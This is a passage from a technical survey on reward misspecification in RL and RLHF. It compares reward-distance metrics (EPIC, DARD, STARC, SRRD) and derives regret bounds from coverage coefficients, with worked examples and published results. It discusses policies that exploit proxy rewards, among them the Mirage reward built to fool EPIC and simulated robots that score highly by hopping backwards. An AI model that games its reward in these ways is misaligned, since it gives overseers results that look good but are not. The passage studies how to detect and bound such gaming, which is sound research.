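|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
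| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chat model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies had much better worst cases in every environment except the tomato grid, where the difference was small. They did better on the true reward in two environments and worse in three.

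All the worst-case figures are negative, even though both methods maximise the worst case and leaving the reference policy unchanged would have scored zero. Training therefore didn't get close to the optimum of its own objective. One likely reason is poor estimates of how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the reference policy does. Both methods get these estimates from a neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and Liu and colleagues found that this network was undertrained in the original experiments. Training it for longer improved the worst case of Laidlaw's method in the glucose task from −27.5 to −8.8. Until these estimates improve, the theorem is best treated as a guide to designing a penalty, because the trained policies don't have its guarantee.

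A stronger assumption can make the worst case positive. Liu and colleagues also trained policies on the assumption that the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxy's features, with unknown weights. In the worst case, these policies gained 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the adversary could use the features of the true reward, such as commute time or political cost, the worst-case results fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee depended on the designer having thought of every relevant feature.

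### What an engineer has to know

The stopping rule and the correlation bound both compare the proxy reward gained per unit of distance with the sine of an angle, since a correlation $\rho$ is the cosine of an angle and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ is its sine. However, they measure distance differently. In a one-step problem, the projected angle gives every action equal weight, while the correlation weights each action by how often the reference policy takes it. If the reference policy chooses uniformly at random, the two angles are equal, and the 54-degree angle in the three-action example corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

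The stopping rule checks each step, so it keeps the gains already made, while the correlation bound only compares the final policy with the reference. In the three-action example with a random reference policy, the bound stays positive until the policy takes C 75% of the time. By then the true return has fallen from its peak of 0.58 back to its starting value of 0.40.

For a language model, the correlation is a more practical input than the angle. Nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so an angle that gives them equal weight mostly measures how the two rewards treat gibberish. An engineer can estimate the correlation from ordinary responses by having experts score a sample from the reference policy. If 100 scored responses give a correlation of 0.6, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of such an interval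 for a cautious policy.

Both inputs require information about the true reward, and a wrong value can greatly reduce the true return. Liu and colleagues trained max-min policies with nine assumed correlations, from 0.1 to 0.9, in four of the environments. Only 13 of the 36 settings gave a higher true return than the reference policy. In the tomato grid, the true return was 8.24 with an assumed correlation of 0.4 and 0.16 with 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the reference policy.

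For their main results, Liu and colleagues chose the assumed correlation that gave the best worst-case return. This method doesn't require true rewards, and the resulting policies beat the reference in all five environments. But each assumed correlation defines a different set of possible rewards, so the worst cases aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose the correlation when it is unknown.

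## Distances between reward functions

An engineer who knows how far a proxy lies from the true reward can work out how much optimisation is safe. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure that distance without training a policy. The best known are EPIC, DARD and STARC. All three remove the differences that don't affect how the two rewards rank policies, rescale both rewards to the same size, and then measure how far apart the results are.

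Suppose actions A, B and C have true rewards (3, 2, 1) and proxy rewards (2, 3, 1). Subtracting the mean from each gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Both vectors have length √2, and dividing by that length leaves them 1 apart, on a scale from 0 to 2. This is a STARC distance that uses the L2 (Euclidean) norm both to normalise the rewards and to measure the distance between them. EPIC converts the correlation between the two rewards, 0.5, into a distance of $\sqrt{(1-0.5)/2} = 0.5$. An agent that maximises the proxy takes B instead of A and loses 1 of the 2 points of true reward between the best and worst actions, so the regret between optimal policies is also 0.5 as a share of that range.

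The match between EPIC and regret is a coincidence, as other proxies for the same true reward show:

| Proxy rewards | EPIC | STARC (L2) | Regret between optimal policies | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1.01 | 0.0015 | 0.0029 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | Undefined | 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 |

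In all five cases, the worst-case regret is between 0.5 and 1 times the STARC distance. In longer problems, subtracting the mean isn't enough to remove the irrelevant differences between reward functions, and the distances differ in how they remove them.

### EPIC

EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, comes from Gleave and colleagues. It removes potential shaping with the formula

$$C_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

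The engineer chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, and the capital letters are independent draws from them. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$, and subtracts a constant.

The robot that gets hints for crossing a room shows how this works. The potential was 10 in the middle of the room and 0 elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.9. If we treat the room as two equally likely states, the hints are 9 for entering the middle, −10 for leaving it, −1 for staying there and 0 for staying elsewhere. They average −5.5 for transitions that start in the middle, 4.5 for those that start elsewhere, and −0.5 overall. The canonical reward for entering the middle is therefore

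$$9 + 0.9 \times (-5.5) - 4.5 - 0.9 \times (-0.5) = 0,$$

and the other three also come to zero. The hints vanish, and only the robot's real task would be left.

EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution over transitions that the engineer also chooses. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

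Correlation ignores scale, so positive scaling drops out too.

Gleave and colleagues prove that this distance limits the regret between optimal policies:

$$J_R(\pi^*_R) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

The constant $K$ measures how well $\mathcal{D}$ covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. At every time step, the probability that either policy makes a given transition must be at most $K$ times that transition's probability under $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is uniform over a finite environment, $K$ is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a grid with 100 squares and 4 moves.

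The bound is attractive because it holds even in untested environments, as long as $K$ is right for them, but it is very loose. In the three-action problem with uniform coverage and no future rewards, $K$ is 3 and the bound allows a loss of more than 50, although the largest possible loss is 2. The distance would have to be below 0.02 for the bound to rule out any possible loss.

### DARD and impossible transitions

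EPIC draws the two states of a transition independently, so computing it requires rewards for transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot jumping across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that no training data covers such transitions, which makes a learned reward's values there close to arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to pick more realistic transitions:

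$$C_{\mathrm{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Now $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The last step is to compute the same Pearson distance as in EPIC.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that has to touch a target. They learned one reward function by regression on reward labels and another from comparisons, then trained a policy on each. The distances below use transitions from random actions and are multiplied by 1,000. All numbers are averages over five runs.

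| Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Learned by regression | 49.7 | 182 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 63.5 | 165 | 32.8 |

Under EPIC, the reward learned from comparisons is closer to the true reward than the other reward is, although the policy trained on it performed far worse. DARD ranks the two rewards correctly, but the gap of 14 between them barely reflects the difference in performance, as one policy earned less than half the return of the other.

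The effect of impossible transitions was clearer in a second environment, where an agent steers between bouncing balls. The regression reward's distance from the true reward was 690 under EPIC and 28 under DARD, and a policy trained on it did as well as one trained on the shaped true reward. When Wulfe and colleagues added the impossible transitions to the training data for the same kind of model, the EPIC distance fell to 14.

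DARD lacks EPIC's protection against a change of environment because it assumes that the transition model will still hold when the agent is in use. It also works badly when neighbouring transitions have nearly the same reward, because it compares each transition with its neighbours, and noise in the reward model then outweighs the real differences between them. This happens, for example, in robotics tasks with short time steps and a reward for being close to the goal.

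DARD also has theoretical gaps. In the last term of its formula, $S''$ follows $s'$ rather than $S'$, so some of the transitions can still be impossible. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with three states in a cycle, where actions make no difference and every possible transition has zero reward. Two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions have a positive DARD distance in this environment, even though all policies are equally good under both. Wulfe and colleagues didn't prove a regret bound for DARD.

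### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove shaping, but they leave S'-redistribution, the change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average fixed. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, removes both. Skalse and colleagues give a simple way to do it, which they call value-adjusted levelling:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

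Here $\tau$ gives the real transition probabilities, $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under that policy. The result is called the advantage of action $a$, which is the extra return from taking $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Averaging over next states removes the effect of redistribution. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ lowers $V^\pi(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, which cancels the shaping terms.

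The remaining steps are to divide each canonical reward by its size and to measure the gap:

$$d(R,\hat R) = m\!\left(\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))},\; \frac{c(\hat R)}{n(c(\hat R))}\right).$$

STARC is a family of distances. The engineer can choose the norm $n$ and the metric $m$, and can replace value-adjusted levelling with another linear method that removes the same differences. The norm can be the range of achievable return, $\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)$. Normalization leaves a canonical reward at zero if it is zero everywhere, which is why the constant proxy (5, 5, 5) was 1 away from the true reward. The section on false assumptions uses a version halved to run from 0 to 1.

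Two rewards have a STARC distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way in the environment used to compute the distance. Every STARC distance is also within constant factors of the projected angle from the last section.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues set two requirements for a good distance. It is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for any two rewards and any policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ with $J_{\hat R}(\pi_2) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)$,

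$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \Big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\Big) \cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

It is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that some pair of policies meeting the same condition loses at least $L$ times the range times the distance. (Completeness also requires a distance of zero between any two rewards under which all policies tie.) Leaving aside true rewards under which all policies tie, the two properties together give

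$$L \cdot d(R,\hat R) \;\le\; \text{worst-case regret} \;\le\; U \cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

If a distance between reward functions is sound, a small distance guarantees that the possible loss is also small. Completeness means that two rewards that are almost interchangeable are never a large distance apart.

Every STARC distance is both sound and complete for finitely many states and actions. Any other distance with both properties must be equivalent to STARC up to constants, because both are within constant factors of the same worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a substantially better measure. Their conclusion assumes that worst-case regret is the right target, and it doesn't account for the size of the constants, which matters a lot in practice.

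EPIC is not sound, even though it has a regret bound, because the bound includes the factor $\lVert R\rVert_2$, the overall size of the true reward. This factor can be very large even when the returns an agent can achieve differ very little.

In an environment with two states and two actions, $a$ and $b$, every action leads to state 1. The true reward for arriving in state 1 is 1 after $a$ and 0 after $b$, and the proxy swaps these values. Both rewards also assign 100 to arriving in state 2 after $a$ and −100 to arriving there after $b$, although neither transition can occur. With uniform coverage, these impossible transitions dominate the correlation between the rewards and raise it to 0.99995, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.005. But the proxy's best policy always takes $b$, the worst possible choice under the true reward, so its regret is the full range of achievable return. Increasing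 the magnitude of the rewards for the impossible transitions from 100 to 1,000 reduces the distance to 0.0005 without changing the regret.

EPIC's bound still holds in this example because $\lVert R\rVert_2$ grows as fast as the distance shrinks, but the bound is at least 45 times the actual loss. Value-adjusted levelling is unaffected by the impossible transitions and puts the two rewards at the largest possible STARC distance.

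EPIC isn't complete either. The section on policy orderings described two rewards that assign 1 and $\varepsilon$ to the outcomes of a single action, in opposite orders. These rewards rank policies identically in every environment, but the EPIC distance between them is greater than zero. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

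STARC avoids this by fixing the environment, so its distances apply only to that environment. Gleave and colleagues describe two grid rewards, one of which has a cliff beside the shortest path. On a dry floor, where every step goes in the chosen direction, the same route is optimal under both rewards. On a slippery floor, the best policy for the cliff reward takes a detour. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 regardless of the floor. A STARC distance computed for the dry floor doesn't cover the slippery one, so an engineer who expects conditions to change has to recompute it for each new environment or rely on EPIC's weaker guarantee.

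### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from synthetic data: one by regression, one from comparisons, and two by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy against each other. They also designed a fifth reward, Mirage, to make EPIC fail. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot, across the wall from the agent's start, where it is higher than at the goal.

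The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, for transitions from random actions, an expert, and a mixture of the two. It also gives true returns, averaged over nine training runs. The last column is for a maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
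| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Of the four learned rewards, the ones with a small distance led to good policies, even after the wall moved. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, so anyone who checked only those policies would have approved both rewards. But new policies trained from scratch on either reward did badly, as expected from their large distances. Four rewards in two well-separated groups are a small sample, though, and the distance didn't clearly predict which of the two good ones would give the higher return.

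Under random coverage, Mirage had a smaller estimated distance from the true reward than any of the learned rewards did. Under expert coverage, that distance was as small as the true reward's estimated distance from itself. Yet the policy trained on Mirage was among the worst. Random exploration rarely reaches the mirage, and the expert gains nothing by going there. The mixture of the two revealed the problem because the expert actions get the agent around the wall and the random actions can then take it to the mirage.

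This is consistent with the regret bound, because Mirage's best policy heads for a place that the expert's data almost never contains, which makes $K$ so large that the bound allows any loss. But an engineer can't tell from the small distance that $K$ is large, and can't compute $K$ without knowing where the optimised policy will go. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. They knew where the mirage was, though, and in practice engineers may not know about such a place until the optimised policy reaches it.

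### How closely the distances track regret

The largest comparison comes from Skalse and colleagues, who generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and computed distances for 49,152 pairs of random rewards. They correlated each distance with the regret between optimal policies:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, value-adjusted levelling, L2 norms | 0.856 |
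| STARC, value-adjusted levelling, L1 norms | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.856 accounts for 73% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC. Value-adjusted levelling outperformed EPIC's method of removing shaping in 40 of 42 combinations of norm and metric. The choice of norm can matter even more, since replacing the L2 norms in EPIC with two versions of a norm that takes the largest single entry cut its correlation with regret from 0.778 to 0.052.

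Two features of the experiment limit what an engineer can take from it. Skalse and colleagues proved their theorems about worst-case regret but measured regret between optimal policies, and that regret can be zero when the distance isn't. They also drew the rewards at random, while an engineer usually has to choose among a few fairly good reward models, and a distance that separates good rewards from terrible ones may be little help in making that choice.

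Exact STARC distances are also practical only in small environments. In Reacher, where states and actions are continuous, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from samples, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A second, less valuable target added | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

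The distances are in the expected order, but the first should be 0 and the last should be 2. The L2 distance of 0.90 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.6, even though the two rewards rank every policy identically. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to the estimate adding up absolute differences, so that errors can't cancel, and argue that it matters little when the aim is to rank rewards. That is true for rewards as different as these, but if the noise floor is 0.9, two reward models at true distances of 0.1 and 0.3 may be impossible to tell apart. The estimate also can't be used in the stopping rule from the last section, which needs the angle itself.

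The Reacher experiments treat the simulator's reward as the true reward, but a simulator's reward can be a poor proxy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes and revises reward code for simulated robots. On walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies got more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped facing backwards scored about as well. A learned reward could be at distance zero from such a benchmark reward and still be far from what the designers want.

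### When data are sparse

EPIC averages over every combination of start state, action and end state, but real data contain few of these. In a grid of 100 squares where the agent moves one square at a time, there are at least 10,000 combinations, but fewer than 400 can occur. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measured the effect of these gaps in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They took eight states with a reward of 1 for every transition, added random shaping with potentials of magnitude up to 20, and computed one canonical reward 1,000 times. With complete data it was always 0, which is the correct value. Its standard deviation was 2.8 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing, several times the size of the reward itself.

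Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) removes shaping with more terms, chosen to fit the transitions that the sample is likely to contain. If $\bar R(X,Y)$ is the average reward for moving from $X$ to $Y$, the canonical reward is

$$\begin{aligned} R(s,a,s') &- \big[\bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma \bar R(S_2,S_6) - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_6)\big] \\ &+ \gamma\big[\bar R(s',S_1) + \gamma \bar R(S_1,S_5) - \gamma \bar R(S_4,S_5)\big] - \gamma \bar R(S_3,S_4). \end{aligned}$$

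$S_1$ and $S_2$ are states that follow $s'$ and $s$, respectively. $S_5$ and $S_6$ follow $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively. $S_3$ covers all the starting states in the sample, and $S_4$ covers the states that follow them. In every term except the last in each bracket, the second state can follow the first, so the data usually include the transition.

Nyanhongo and colleagues compare the largest shaping error each method can leave behind, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The limit is $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ is the largest unshaped reward. These worst-case limits assume that the two samples contain the same transitions and that almost none of the realistic transitions are missing.

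In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid, SRRD recognised shaped copies of the same reward with far less data than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC was hardly better than comparing the raw rewards. A second test used each distance to identify which agent had produced a set of behaviour. The rewards were either inferred from the behaviour or defined by hand. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 settings and than DARD in 24. Neither experiment measured how well the distances predict regret, which is a different task from recognising an agent.

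The comparison excludes STARC on the grounds that computing a value function can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which a direct distance is meant to avoid. This objection is partly valid in large environments. But value-adjusted levelling needs the value of only one fixed policy, which can be as simple as acting at random, so there is no need to find a good policy.

### Language models

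For a single-turn chat model, shaping adds the same offset to every score for a given prompt. The engineer can therefore canonicalise the reward just by subtracting from each score the average score of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. This is value-adjusted levelling with the reference policy as $\pi$.

Without subtracting each prompt's average reward, the Pearson distance can make a bad reward model look accurate. Suppose two prompts have two responses each, with true rewards of 1 and 2 for the first prompt and 11 and 12 for the second. A reward model gives them scores of 2 and 1 for the first prompt and 12 and 11 for the second. It scores the worse response higher for both prompts, but its raw scores have a correlation of 0.98 with the true rewards, for a Pearson distance of 0.1. After subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the true rewards, the correlation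 is −1 and the distance is 1.

Training on comparisons does not prevent such offsets. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on evaluating reward models across prompts, points out that the share of a reward model's variance that lies between prompts can take any value from 0 to just below 1 without affecting the Bradley-Terry loss or any pairwise accuracy. Gleave and colleagues had found the same flaw in a simpler distance based on the correlation between episode returns. When the starting state varies, shaping can push that distance to 0 or 1.

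With the offsets removed and responses weighted by how often the reference policy gives them, EPIC and the L2 version of STARC both reduce to the correlation used in the last section, with $\rho = 1 - 2D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}^2$. The correlation bound is more useful than EPIC's own guarantee because it covers mild optimisation as well as optimal policies. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for every prompt, best-of-N is certain to improve true reward when the EPIC distance is below about 0.54 for N = 4, 0.35 for N = 16 and 0.18 for N = 100.

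The distance guarantees almost nothing for a policy that fully optimises the reward model. Such a policy always gives the response that the reward model scores highest. If that response is 100 tokens long and the reference policy assigns each token a probability of one half, the response's probability is about $10^{-30}$, so $K$ is about $10^{30}$.

Weighting all responses equally, as the plain L2 norm does, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 10,000 possible responses, half with a true reward of 1 and half with 0, and the reward model is right about all of them except one bad response, to which it gives 2. The STARC distance is only 0.04, but the policy that maximises the reward model always chooses the bad response and gets a true reward of 0. With a million responses, the distance falls to 0.004 and the loss is the same. STARC is still sound for any fixed number of responses,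 but the constant $U$ has to grow at least as fast as the square root of that number, and the number of possible texts is enormous. A metric based on the largest single error would detect the bad response, but only if that response were sampled, which is unlikely among so many.

All of these distances also require the true reward or a substitute for it. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain ground-truth rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways around this requirement.

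A benchmark's creators could spend heavily on one good approximation of the true reward and measure other reward models against it. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the approximation is within 0.2 of the true reward, a reward model that is 0.1 from the approximation is at most 0.3 from the true reward. The creators would still have to establish the 0.2 bound. They could instead compare reward models with one another and trust the largest cluster, since several methods arrived at similar answers. The models' agreement is weak evidence if they learned from the same judges, because a mistaken assumption about how people choose leads all of them to the same wrong reward.

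Few studies have applied these distances to large models. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies EPIC to vision-language models that score an agent's behaviour in simulated tasks where the true reward is known. Fine-tuning brought the models closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

For text, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares reward models with a larger "gold" reward model that stands in for the true reward. It rescales each model's scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then applies the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Rescaling removes an offset shared by all prompts, but not offsets that differ between prompts. More seriously, the measure compares the two collections of scores without matching them response by response. The rewards (3, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 3) contain the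 same three numbers, so their discrepancy is zero, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders. The measure therefore can't establish that two reward models agree, though it can detect a change in the shape of a model's score distribution.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, avoids the need for a true reward by comparing a reward function with human preferences directly. As *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines it, the coefficient is

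$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs of trajectories on which the person and the reward function agree, $Q$ is the number on which they disagree, and $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs that only the reward function or only the person considers tied. It runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A reward function that agrees with the person on 80 of 100 pairs, with no ties, scores 0.6.

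Without ties, Kendall's tau is twice the ranking accuracy (the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right) minus 1, so the two measures carry the same information. Both ignore the size of the gaps between rewards. For example, the rewards (3, 2, 1) and (10, 2, 1) for three actions agree on every pair of actions and get a perfect score, although they rank some policies differently.

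## From test error to regret

Engineers usually test a reward model by averaging over held-out data, for example with mean squared error or ranking accuracy, rather than by measuring its distance from another reward function. A small average error doesn't guarantee that the optimised policy has low regret. To bound the regret, one has to multiply the error by a coverage coefficient, which measures how far the policy has moved from the test data.

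### Why the error gets multiplied

Take a single prompt, and let the test responses come from the reference policy. The error on a response is $e(y) = \hat R(y) - R(y)$. The reward model misjudges the return of a policy $\pi$ by the average error on that policy's responses, which we can rewrite as a weighted average over the test distribution:

$$J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\,e(y)\right].$$

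By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the root mean squared error on the test distribution, we get

$$\big|J_{\hat R}(\pi) - J_R(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C_\pi}\;\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence discussed in the section on safe optimisation. It is 1 if the policy is the same as the reference policy. If the policy drops half of the reference policy's responses (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest, the coefficient is 2 and the error can grow by a factor of about 1.4. If the policy gives a response that the reference policy never gives, the coefficient is infinite and the test error provides no guarantee.

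*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a similar bound that multiplies the mean absolute error by the largest probability ratio, much as EPIC's regret bound uses the constant $K$. It also proves that errors concentrated where the ratio is largest can come arbitrarily close to this worst case.

### One bad response in ten thousand

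Suppose the reference policy produces a certain bad response with probability 0.0001. The response's true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 1.1. The model scores every other response correctly, and the highest reward among them is 1.

This reward model scores very well on the usual tests. Its mean squared error is $0.0001 \times 1.1^2 = 0.000121$. Fewer than 0.02% of sampled pairs contain the bad response, so its ranking accuracy is at least 99.98%. But a policy that fully optimises the learned reward gives the bad response every time, and if true rewards run from 0 to 1, that policy has the largest possible regret.

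The coverage coefficient of that policy is 10,000, so the bound on the error in its return is $100 \times 0.011 = 1.1$. The actual error is also 1.1, because the learned return is 1.1 and the true return is 0. The bound is exact because the error and the probability ratio are both zero on every other response. The same calculation applies if the "bad response" is a class of responses that share a flaw and have a total probability of 0.0001.

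Milder optimisation is much safer. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it is among the N samples:

| N | Chance that best-of-N returns the bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 16 | 0.16% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |

RLHF with a KL penalty can go wrong more suddenly. If half of the other responses have reward 1 and half have reward 0, the trained policy gives the bad response about 3% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$ and about 80% of the time at $\beta = 0.01$.

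The mean squared error is also hard to measure. A test set of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the bad response. The measured error is then zero, and multiplying it by 100 still gives zero. The inequality holds for the error over the whole distribution, which a sample can badly underestimate.

### Shifts in prompts and shifts in policy

The prompts that users send can also differ from the prompts in the training data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the Cauchy-Schwarz bound for RLHF with both kinds of shift. They show that the multiplier is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor:

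$$\sqrt{C} \;\le\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_{\mathrm{label}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\mathrm{label}}(x)}\right)^{2}\right]}}_{\text{prompts}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\sup_x \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{2}\right]}}_{\text{policy}}.$$

Here $\rho_{\mathrm{label}}$ is the distribution of labelled prompts and $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts in use. Suppose coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the prompts in use, and the mix is otherwise the same. The prompt factor is then 1.4. For best-of-16 with continuous scores, the policy factor is 2.9. A root mean squared error of 0.05 on the training data could therefore become an error of 0.20 in the policy's return, on a scale from 0 to 1. Labelling more coding questions would reduce the prompt factor, and labelling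 responses from the new policy would reduce the policy factor.

The full bound of Tang and colleagues covers the gap between the measured return and the true return, including the KL penalty. It adds a term for sampling error and another for clipping, the common practice of capping the log-probability ratios used to estimate the penalty. With 10,000 test prompts, one response to each, $\beta = 0.05$ and a cap of 10, the sampling term is about 0.06 at 95% confidence. Using four times as many prompts would halve this term but leave the 0.20 unchanged.

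### What regret adds

Regret compares the chosen policy with a better one, $\pi^*$, so the reward model can do harm by overrating the first or underrating the second. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the learned reward, applying the bound to both policies gives

$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}} + \varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}.$$

The term for $\pi^*$ is often small because the reference policy may already give good responses fairly often. The term for $\hat\pi$ poses the greater risk, as in the rare-response example.

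Pessimism removes this second term by maximising the learned return minus the largest error it could contain, $J_{\hat R}(\pi) - \varepsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. This quantity never exceeds the true return, and for $\pi^*$ it is at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$ below the true return. The policy that maximises this quantity therefore has regret at most $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\pi^*}}$.

In the example, always giving the bad response has a pessimistic value of $1.1 - 1.1 = 0$. If half of the other responses have a reward of 1, choosing among that half has a pessimistic value of 0.98. Regret is then guaranteed to be at most 0.03, compared with 1 for the plain maximiser.

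*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also finds that a greedy learner's guarantee requires good coverage of every policy it might choose, while a pessimistic learner's guarantee requires good coverage of only the best policy. However, the pessimistic learner must know in advance the reference policy's probabilities and a useful upper bound on the reward model's error. If that bound is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is far too high, the learned policy barely differs from the reference policy.

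### How large N should be

Best-of-N can't make any response more than N times as likely as it was, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. The reward model therefore overrates the responses that best-of-N selects by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ on average. In the example, this limit is 0.04 at N = 16, where the actual error is 0.002, and 1.1 at N = 10,000, where the actual error is 0.70.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a regret guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of order

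$$\frac{C_{\pi^*}}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

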